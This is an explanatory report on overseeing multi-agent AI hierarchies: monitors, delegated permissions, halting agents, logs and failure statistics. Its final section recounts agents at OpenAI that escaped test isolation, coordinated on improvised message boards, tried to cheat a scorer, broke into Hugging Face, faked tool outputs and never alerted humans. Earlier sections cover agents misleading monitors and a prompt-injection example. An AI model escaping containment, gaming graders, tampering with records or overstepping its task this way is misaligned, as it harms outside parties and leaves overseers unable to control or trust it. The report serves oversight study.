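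The chain can also end with a person who tests the monitor. Reading a random sample of its decisions reveals little when harm is rare. In the example of a million actions, the monitor passes about 990,000, of which 10 are harmful. A person who reads 1,000 of these has about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the harmful ones. She learns more by planting known examples, as Anthropic did when it tested human reviewers. If she plants 200 harmful actions and the monitor catches 180, she can reasonably estimate its detection rate at 90 per cent, but only for the kinds of harm she included.

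Several monitors may also share blind spots. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may make correlated errors, especially if they all run on the same model. Zhao and colleagues used a model from DeepSeek to diagnose agents that ran on models from Alibaba and OpenAI, to avoid having a model judge itself. They did not test how much this helped, and models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

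Giving a monitor different information may help more than giving it a different model. For example, a monitor that can check the official register of care homes may detect that the lead agent's list leaves out the children's home. A monitor that reads only the lead agent's instructions would probably miss this.

The most serious objection is that agents might mislead a monitor, or that a monitor might side with them. The oversight game does not address this danger, because Overman and Bayati assume that the agent cooperates. They designed the game for cases in which people trust an agent too much or cannot keep up with its decisions. They distinguish it from AI control research, such as that of Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), which tests safeguards against models that try to subvert them.

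Kim and colleagues tested their system with some agents instructed to underrate risks and avoid escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of these agents rose, but remained higher than those of two other medical systems. The layers therefore provided some protection, but these agents followed a fixed instruction, so the test does not show how the system would cope with agents that adapted to it.

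Designers can make a monitor less dependent on the honesty of the agents it watches. They can give it records that come directly from the tools, and prevent the agents from altering those records or the monitor's instructions. These measures do not help if the monitor itself is unreliable, so designers can require both the monitor and a person to approve irreversible actions. The person's approval adds little, though, if she sees only the monitor's summary.

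## What passes between the levels of a hierarchy

Goals, permissions and orders to stop pass down a hierarchy, while reports and records pass up it. Any of them can change or disappear when one level hands them to the next. For example, a person who approves an action after reading a monitor's summary depends on that summary reaching her intact.

### How much of a purpose survives

Williamson used this loss to explain why firms cannot grow without limit in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), he drew on Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed on a story or a picture one after another, each working only from the previous version.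 After eighteen people had redrawn an owl in turn, it had become a recognisable cat. People in such chains may be satisfied that they have passed on everything important.

If each level keeps the same fraction a of what it receives, then

share of the purpose that reaches the workers = a^h,

where h is the number of handovers between the top and the workers. Suppose that each handover keeps 95 per cent, an illustrative figure, and that the hierarchy has 10,000 workers. If each supervisor has ten subordinates, the hierarchy needs four levels of supervisors and therefore four handovers. If each has a hundred, it needs only two:

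| | 10 subordinates each | 100 subordinates each |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of supervisors | 4 | 2 |
| Supervisors in total | 1,111 | 101 |
| Share of the purpose kept | 0.95⁴ = 81 per cent | 0.95² = 90 per cent |

The flatter hierarchy keeps more of the purpose with far fewer supervisors, but each supervisor has to watch a hundred agents. That leaves less time to explain each task and notice misunderstandings, so each handover may keep less than 95 per cent. If each keeps only about 90 per cent, two handovers leave about 81 per cent, the same as in the taller hierarchy. Below that, the taller hierarchy keeps more.

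*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* calculates the structure that minimises the combined cost of wages and slow decisions. It finds that supervisors near the bottom should have more subordinates than those near the top, though the difference shrinks as wages matter less compared with delay. In a hierarchy of software agents, computing costs would take the place of wages.

Williamson's fraction stays constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn added a feedback loop, in which a superior with poor information asks poor questions, gets worse answers and then gives worse orders. In eight of their ten simulated runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions. The collapse depended on their assumption that poor questions do disproportionate damage. When they first assumed that answers worsen only in proportion to the questions, control did not collapse.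 They acknowledge that the model proves nothing, but it describes a risk for a lead agent that plans each batch of work from summaries of the last one.

### Where agents differ from employees

A lead agent that rewrites a request in its own words for each worker is doing much the same thing as the people who redrew the owl. Williamson's loss also arises even when everyone shares the same goals. These parts of the model apply well to agents.

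The model fits less well when a worker can read the original request. A program can easily attach the rescuers' exact words to every task, and a worker that has them can notice if its instructions left something out. In a related debate among economists, Marris and Mueller claimed that effective monitoring could stop errors from accumulating, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their reply holds when each level receives only the version from the level above, but not when the bottom level can also consult the first version. However, a long request takes up space in every worker's context window, and some of it may be confidential.

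An agent can also have the same words as its supervisor without understanding them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that a manager can rely on an employee's training and knowledge of the organisation, and can ask whether the employee sees why something matters. They doubt that any of this works reliably with an AI agent. They therefore want people to write down in advance what a colleague would pick up at work, namely the values, the limits and when to ask, and to revise this after inspecting what the agent did. In their example, an agent that handles a research leader's email has to know which correspondents may hear about unpublished work, which a human secretary would learn partly from experience.

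In *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) note that a military commander and a human crew share a language and an education, which helps the commander trust that the crew understands a mission's purpose. An unmanned vehicle can read an order in a standard message format, but the commander still has little idea how its neural network will process the order. In a simulation, a team of vehicles with learned tactics let no threats through when it grew from seven vehicles to eleven, while a team following a fixed script gained no significant benefit from the extra vehicles. But Lange and colleagues found the learned tactics hard to interpret, so a commander may stop a vehicle that is doing the right thing or let one continue that is not. They suggest that commanders and vehicles train together and that vehicles first learn by imitating people.

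Agents also differ from employees in how their mistakes combine. The formula applies when each level loses something different, but agents that run on the same model can share blind spots, as monitors can. If they all misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, the whole loss happens at the first handover and later levels repeat it.

An agent may also fail to object to a flawed instruction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Current models tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slightly wrong instruction can pass through a long chain without any agent questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to ask for clarification when a request is technically safe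 but ambiguous in context.

A single percentage also doesn't show which part of the purpose was lost. The flood rescuers can accept the loss of the preferred photo size, but not of the ban on flying over the airfield. Such a limit should not depend on each level repeating it correctly, so the designer can build it into what each agent is able to do.

### Permissions that shrink on the way down

An agent should have only the access its task needs. Suppose a worker looking up closed roads opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the list of care-home residents to a stranger. If the worker has the rescuers' full access, it may send the email, and the mail system will accept it because the login is valid. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program to misuse its legitimate authority. If the worker can only read road reports,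 it cannot send the email.

A supervisor should also be unable to grant more authority than it has. Otherwise a lead agent without access to medical records could start a worker with access and ask it what the records contain. Tomašev and colleagues go further and require each agent to pass on only the strict subset of its permissions that the sub-task needs. For the evacuation, the permissions might shrink like this:

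| Party | Can read | Can do | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue coordinator | Medical records, care-home register, road reports | Send evacuation notices, order buses, start agents | End of the emergency |
| Lead agent | Care-home register, road reports | Draft notices, start workers | 18:00 |
| Road worker | Road reports | Send its findings to the lead agent | 14:00 |

Some tasks need access that the lead agent lacks. For example, a worker that counts wheelchair users has to read medical records. The lead agent has no authority to grant access to those records, so the coordinator has to grant it directly to the worker. The worker has to return the count without the names, and the lead agent can then use the result.

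Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work. Access to sensitive systems would begin when a task needs it, end with the task, and might require a person's approval. They also distinguish permission to act from permission to delegate, because an agent may be able to do a job but unable to judge whether another agent can. They did not test how well the proposed framework works.

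Natural-language instructions are a poor substitute for formal permissions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) note that people's interpretation of terms such as "sensitive data" varies with context, and that malicious text can override an instruction. They recommend formal rules about resources, such as which folders an agent can open, because ordinary software can enforce these whatever the language model does. A person could still write "allow everything about project Alpha except the financial folders", and a language model would translate this into rules for her to correct and approve.

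The translation is another handover, and the model might miss a financial folder with an unusual name. South and colleagues leave tests of the translation's reliability to future work. They also warn of approval fatigue, which users of coding agents experience as well.

Even correct permissions don't stop every harmful combination of actions. One worker may be allowed to read residents' records and another to send email. If the first passes a record to the second, the second can email it out, which neither worker could do alone. Someone with harmful intentions can also split a task into parts that each look innocent, as Tomašev and colleagues observe.

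### Showing whom an agent acts for

To enforce these limits, a service has to know which agent is calling and who authorised it. Many websites already use a standard called OAuth 2.0 for a similar purpose, such as letting a calendar service read a traveller's airline bookings. The calendar receives a token, a digital credential that it presents to the airline, so the traveller doesn't have to share her airline password. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, adds information about who the user is.

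South and colleagues extend these standards to agents with three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent, and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the person signs, links the two and sets out what the agent can do. It should state when it expires or how to revoke it, and it can include an address for logging the agent's actions.

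The coordinator would log in with an identity provider and register the lead agent there. She would then issue the delegation token, which the agent would present to the bus company. The company would verify the tokens with the provider before accepting an order. This check establishes who authorized the agent, but not whether the order makes sense.

A description of an agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it a file that includes a video, which the agent cannot watch. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard warning that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information that the agent couldn't process video, it could have requested human review of the file.

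Delegating authority gets harder when the lead agent starts agents of its own. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes a single step of delegation, from one client to one service, and a person present to consent. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend either to let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent look like the user, or to issue broad permanent keys. Both practices make it harder to establish later who did what. The review found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable record of the whole delegation chain, the sequence of parties through which the task and its authority pass.

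Several proposals try to fill this gap. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would have services check every link in the delegation chain and reject any step that grants more permissions than the delegator has. It also recommends time limits and lets an organisation cap the chain's length. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which lends it specific permissions for a set period. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds delegation chains to a company's existing access rules without rewriting them. These schemes depend on services adopting them, since a signed chain does not protect a bus company that accepts any order with a valid password.

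### Stopping agents that other agents started

An order to stop has to reach agents that the person giving it may not know exist. Stopping the lead agent doesn't necessarily stop its workers, which may run on other machines with their own credentials. In the hierarchy of 10,000 workers with ten subordinates per supervisor, if one of the ten supervisors just below the top fails to pass on the order, the 1,110 agents beneath it keep running while the other nine branches stop.

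A more reliable halt would not depend on each level to relay it:

1. The system blocks all agents from starting new ones. Otherwise a worker could start a replacement while the halt is under way.
2. It cancels the credentials of the whole chain, so that outside services refuse further requests.
3. It sends the stop order directly to every agent on a central list, which it updates each time an agent starts another.
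4. It compares the confirmations with the list and shuts down the machines of any agents that have not replied.
5. A person or program checks what the agents left unfinished.

Tomašev and colleagues propose the second step as an automatic circuit breaker. If a monitoring system flags an agent's behaviour as suspicious, or the agent's reliability record suddenly worsens, its active tokens become invalid all along the chain. This works only where something checks the token. An agent deleting files on its own machine may not need a token, so somebody has to stop the program itself.

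Credentials that expire quickly provide a backup when a halt command cannot reach an agent. If each credential lasts five minutes, the agent loses its access within five minutes. With 10,000 agents, the system has to renew about 33 credentials a second. Cutting the lifetime to 30 seconds raises that to about 333, and even a short failure of the renewal service would then stop the whole swarm. The designer has to weigh that risk against the damage an agent could do in the extra four and a half minutes that the longer lifetime allows.

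Automatic halts can also do harm when the alarm is false. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one failure could set off a cascade of reassigned tasks, or that a task could be passed back and forth between barely qualified agents. They suggest waiting periods before a task can be reassigned again. In an evacuation, stopping one branch may be safer than stopping everything, if the fault is confined to that branch.

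### Half-finished actions

Stopping in the middle of a task can leave things worse than either finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent has cancelled a care home's usual minibus and is about to book a larger bus when the order to stop arrives. If it stops immediately, the residents have no transport.

The right response depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible. If a critical task is irreversible, they want the system to stop it immediately or refer it to a human. A designer has to define "stop" separately for each task. In the minibus example, it could mean restoring the old booking, completing the new one, or handing the case to a dispatcher with a note that the home has no bus.

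Software can simplify some of these cases by preparing all the changes and then applying them together. The agent would reserve the large bus first and cancel the minibus only when the reservation is certain, so a halt before that point leaves the minibus booked. Emails are harder, because nobody can recall a notice that staff at a home have already read. If a halt interrupts a batch of 60 notices after the 35th, whoever resumes the work needs to know which homes have received one. Sending all 60 again could make staff think a second evacuation is under way.

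### When a drone loses its link

A drone in flight can't simply stop, and a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive any order. The designer therefore has to choose its response before take-off. A drone in the flood survey could do one of the following:

| Response | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the search | The area is safe and the task is only to take photographs | Nobody can call the drone back when a rescue helicopter arrives |
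| Hover | The link is likely to return within seconds | The battery drains while the drone blocks the airspace |
| Fly back to the launch point | The drone has enough charge and a clear route | Jamming sends forty drones back at the same time |
| Land immediately | There is open, dry ground below | The drone comes down on water, a roof or people |

The designer can combine these responses. A drone might hover for 20 seconds in case the interruption is brief, then fly home at a height reserved for it, or land on the nearest safe ground if its battery cannot last the journey. It could detect the loss of its link with a heartbeat signal like the one in the robots of Mathews and colleagues. If no signal arrives within a set time, the drone starts its prepared response whatever the cause, because it usually can't tell whether its own radio has failed, an obstacle is in the way or someone is jamming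 the link.

Other people in the area also need to know what a drone will do if it loses its link. A helicopter pilot can avoid the drone more easily if its route home is fixed, so a predictable response may be better than a clever one. The supervisor should be able to change the response before a risky part of the mission, but the drone will not receive changes sent after the link fails.

A similar question arises when a software agent loses contact with its lead agent. Unlike an aircraft in flight, the agent can usually pause safely, so pausing is a reasonable default. But pausing can cause problems partway through a task, such as when the agent has cancelled the minibus and not yet booked a replacement.

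### What reports leave out

Reports have to get shorter on the way up. Suppose that each of 10,000 workers writes one page and each supervisor condenses the pages from below into one. With ten subordinates per supervisor, the person at the top reads 10 pages, and the text has gone through three rounds of condensing. With a hundred subordinates per supervisor, she reads 100 pages, and the text has gone through only one round. A flatter hierarchy thus gives her more detail and fewer chances for distortion, but also more to read.

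Moore describes two ways upward reporting can fail. Leaders lose touch with events below when too little information reaches them, and are overwhelmed when too much does. Williamson similarly argues that as an organization grows, a chief executive who is already fully occupied can take in news from a new department only by giving up detail about the old ones.

Shortening a report can also change its meaning. A worker might write, "I could not find a list of residents for the Riverside home." Its supervisor might shorten this to "Riverside: no residents listed", and the lead agent might then list the home as empty. Each edit looks small, but rescuers could leave people behind as a result. A form that separates "we checked and found none" from "we could not check" would prevent this mistake.

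### False reports of success

A report can also be wrong from the start. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an industry list of failures seen in deployed agents, which includes tasks that agents partly completed or only claimed to have completed. An agent can make a false claim without intending to deceive, for example by taking the absence of an error message as a sign that an email was sent. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without a clear error signal.

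Cemri (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, made the best-known early attempt to count such failures, with twelve co-authors. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, the version based on just over 200 recorded runs divided them as follows:

- Problems in the specification or design of the system: 41.8 per cent.
- Agents working at cross purposes: 36.9 per cent.
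- Missing or poor checking of results: 21.3 per cent.

These are shares of the failures, not of all runs. *AgenTracer* (2025) cites the study for failure rates of up to 86.7 per cent in popular frameworks, but those systems used models that are now well out of date, so the study's categories are likely to stay useful longer than its rates. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* includes more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks. The researchers derived the categories from 150 runs, and human annotators agreed closely when applying them, scoring 0.88 where 1 is perfect agreement.

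Later work has applied the same categories to other systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports these rates for its own agents:

| Failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps without progress | 15.7 per cent |
| Ignoring the task's instructions | 11.8 per cent |
| Approving a wrong result | 9.1 per cent |
| Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8 per cent |
| Stopping too early | 6.2 per cent |
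| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 per cent |
| Withholding relevant information | 0.8 per cent |

The tasks and agents differ from those in the earlier study, so comparing the figures doesn't show whether agents have improved. In this system, though, agents rarely withheld information. They more often approved wrong results, a problem that more reporting would not fix.

Whether an act counts as a failure can also depend on whom the agent works for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents each have private information and act for different people. In such a team, a care home's agent might refuse to give rescuers a medical file. The rescuers' lead agent may record this as a lack of cooperation, while the home considers the refusal correct.

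### Errors that later agents build on

An agent that receives a confident report has little reason to check it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which each agent used the previous agent's output to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline ended with a confident estimate that the evidence did not support. A supervisor reading only the last report would have seen nothing wrong.

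The largest recent count, by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, covers debates between agents. They ran 7,300 tasks with questions from fields such as medicine, finance and programming, and analysed 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9 per cent of these, the agents failed to correct or recover from an error, and in 83.4 per cent they had trouble reaching agreement. The first figure is high partly because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct an error.

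The comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative:

| Problem | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Agreeing too early | 20 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8 per cent | 60 per cent |

Successful groups made ordinary mistakes about as often as failed ones but were much better at recovering from them. Many failures emerged in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Larger teams were more likely to drop a correct answer given by only a minority of agents, and increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

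These agents were mostly peers, so the figures don't directly measure reports in a chain of command. When Pitre and colleagues introduced a hierarchy, the agents switched back and forth between answers less often but failed about as often overall. The experiments used open models, some of them small, and stronger models may recover better. Letting agents look up documents made the largest difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require several facts.

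This suggests that a supervisor should receive, along with a group's conclusion, some of the evidence for it and any objection the group overruled. For example, a mail server's delivery record is better evidence that a notice went out than a worker's statement. A supervisor can't check every claim this way, but can check the ones that would do the most harm if they were false.

Tomašev and colleagues propose signed reports for longer delegation chains. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, B checks C's work, signs a report on it and includes that in its own report to A. A checks how well B supervises instead of watching C directly. The signature shows that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since. B could still sign a report without checking C's work, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent party certify B's methods.

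### What a log must contain

When something goes wrong, an outsider has to work out where. Suppose an evacuation list omits a children's home by the river. The final list would look the same whether the rescuers forgot to ask for the home, the lead agent narrowed the request, a worker missed an entry in the register, or a supervisor deleted the home from a summary.

Diagnosing the cause of a failure from the final result alone is unreliable. *MAESTRO* gave several language models a multi-agent system's final response and the correct answer, and the models disagreed about the detailed cause of the failure. *AgenTracer* trains a small model to find the responsible agent from a record of the whole run. *AgenTracer* had to generate its own training examples because two earlier collections contained only 200 and 127 human-labelled failures.

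To reconstruct a decision, an outsider needs at least the following for each step:

- Which agent acted, which model and version it ran on, and which agent or person started it.
- The exact instruction it received, along with the original request.
- The permissions it had at that moment, who granted them and when they expired.
- The information it had, including messages from other agents and results from tools.
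- What it produced, which action it requested and what the tool recorded as having happened.
- Any approval, refusal, correction or order to stop, with the time and what the person or monitor saw when deciding.

With the instruction in the log, the outsider can see that the rescuers asked for "care homes" but the lead agent told its worker to find "homes for the elderly". The worker followed its instructions. If the log had contained only the worker's searches, the mistake would have looked like the worker's.

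The log has to include each agent's output as well as its input, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. The log also needs an identifier that links each task to the one it came from. Clocks on different machines may differ by more than the time between two messages, so timestamps alone may put events in the wrong order.

The log should also include an agent's explanation of its own reasoning, but only as a record of what the agent wrote. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happened inside it. If an agent wrote that it had checked the register, but the register shows no request from that agent, the outsider should trust the register's record. Tomašev and colleagues also want the record of who delegated what to whom to be impossible to change afterwards.

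Baum and colleagues expect the person in charge to read such records even when nothing has gone wrong, and to use them to improve the next instructions. They distinguish failures in her specification, the system's translation of it, the agent's compliance and her inspection of the results. These need different repairs. A more compliant agent, for example, would not help if the instructions were wrong.

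A complete evacuation log would contain residents' medical details, and a swarm can produce far more text than anyone can read. Engineers can store the sensitive contents separately under stricter access and put a digital fingerprint of each file in the main log, so that an investigator can later verify that nobody has changed the file. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that an agent ran a calculation correctly, which don't reveal the data. An outsider who needs to know whether the right homes were on the list would still need somebody to read the entries. Some operators must by law keep certain records, but a log that meets the legal minimum may still lack the instruction that explains a mistake.

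## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents to measure their hacking ability, and had meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not find evidence of the attack until 20 July.

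Two reports from 26 August describe the case. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's systems and its response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and wrote. Two staff members of METR, an independent research group that studies AI risks, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Redwood has no separate report, but its website has a summary of the joint one by Greenblatt, under the same title.

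### From a missing file to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data called a flag. In many of the tasks, the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Most of the attack came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some of these agents had budgets that let them run for days.

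The agents all had access to an internal store of software packages. They turned it into a message board and later into a route to the internet:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own.
- **26 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' traffic made the store unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
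- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards.
- **11 July:** They obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems early in the morning and were running their own code there by the afternoon.
- **12 July:** At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including several that were coordinating the attack. METR does not know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.
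- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

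OpenAI learned of the connection partly by accident, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already done so because it had found them in its own investigation.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, still in light use, that the earlier shutdowns had missed.

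### How the agents organised themselves

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents wanted a general way to make ExploitGym's automatic scorer accept a cheated answer. They worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, mainly as a search for information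 about the scorer.

The agents took on several roles:

- The founder of the main board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget.
- That agent became the leading coordinator. It divided the work into projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often delegated parts of them to others.
- Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing.
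- Owners looked after shared files and tools, and could ask others to hold off from changing them.
- During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes".

The agents also invented their own form of on-the-loop control, in which an agent announced a plan and others could veto it. This sometimes worked. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown and, after no one vetoed, restored the file from a copy. The owner later thanked it. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and proceeded when none came. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

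Stopping the leading coordinator would probably not have stopped the attack. Its share of assignments had fallen from about 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July, as others took over. METR also had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified only 25 as motivated at least partly by an assignment or division of labour, though METR did not check these labels closely.

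### Objections that never reached a person

Before the attack, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. Many of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to participate because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another continued but chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that cast the veto was probably taking part in the attack itself, so its objection ruled out one method without challenging the attack.

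No agent in METR's records alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one, as in the remark "We can notify? No user." Others treated the board as the proper authority. One agent that came across a private key in some logs addressed its call for urgent containment to the board. Such reports went to other agents, which had the same incentive to continue.

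### Four warnings before OpenAI stopped the runs

Several layers of supervision should have caught the agents. The isolated test environment was the first, and it failed. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but used them mainly on its internal coding agents and much less on research runs. That left security tools, which watch networks and accounts, and the staff who respond to their alerts. These did produce warnings:

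| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing two days later |
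| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity in the research systems | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

By 6 July, the OpenAI responders of 27 June had known about the board for at least nine days. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not realize that the board existed or that the messages were important. They repaired the store as damaged software and let the agents start again.

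The alert of 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face, and more than eight days after agents first took data from Hugging Face. During the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents gained control of further parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. In the Hugging Face attack, they had gone from running code in one place to high-level access across several groups of the company's machines in under 13 hours. A team that learned of the break-in the next morning would therefore have been too late to prevent most of it. The useful time to intervene was before 11 July, when the warnings were about agents communicating and leaving their test environment.

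### Why investigators needed AI to read the records

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's main evidence was the 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average was only one million, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

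The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records.

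The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Some of the attackers had run on the same model as these analysts. METR found no case of an analyst lying but says it may have missed one.

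The records were not fully reliable either. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which agents had faked a tool's output. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different logs. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were mostly trying to fool automatic checks and showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

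OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine. Its first selection of transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and METR obtained a nearly complete set only on its third visit. Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI responded. Most of what is known about why supervision failed therefore comes from OpenAI, although METR's report is strong evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July.

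### Isolation, monitoring or training

One explanation is that the isolation was too weak. Agents that were supposed to be separate shared a store and, until July, a login to it. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the routes to the internet that it knew about, but thousands of agents kept searching for new ones, and agents were back online just after midnight on 8 July.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The dates support this reading, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

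The third explanation is that the agents had learned this behaviour from OpenAI's training. The company believes that training with an official collaboration tool led its models to use improvised channels as well. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. Agents had also been rewarded for cheating. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive score.

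An impossible task seems to have led agents to look for a way to cheat, so cooperation alone does not explain who joined. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In METR's sample of 100 attackers, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and only 21 in helping other agents. Cooperation made the search for a way to cheat far more powerful. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

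CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. The evidence supports the view that both failed, but the training problems were harder to correct in time. OpenAI discovered many of them only by reviewing old records after the attack. By 5 July, however, it already knew that someone had taken over the store, and some of its staff knew that agents were using it to communicate. Keeping the tests switched off until someone had connected those facts would have prevented this attack, whatever the agents had learned in training.

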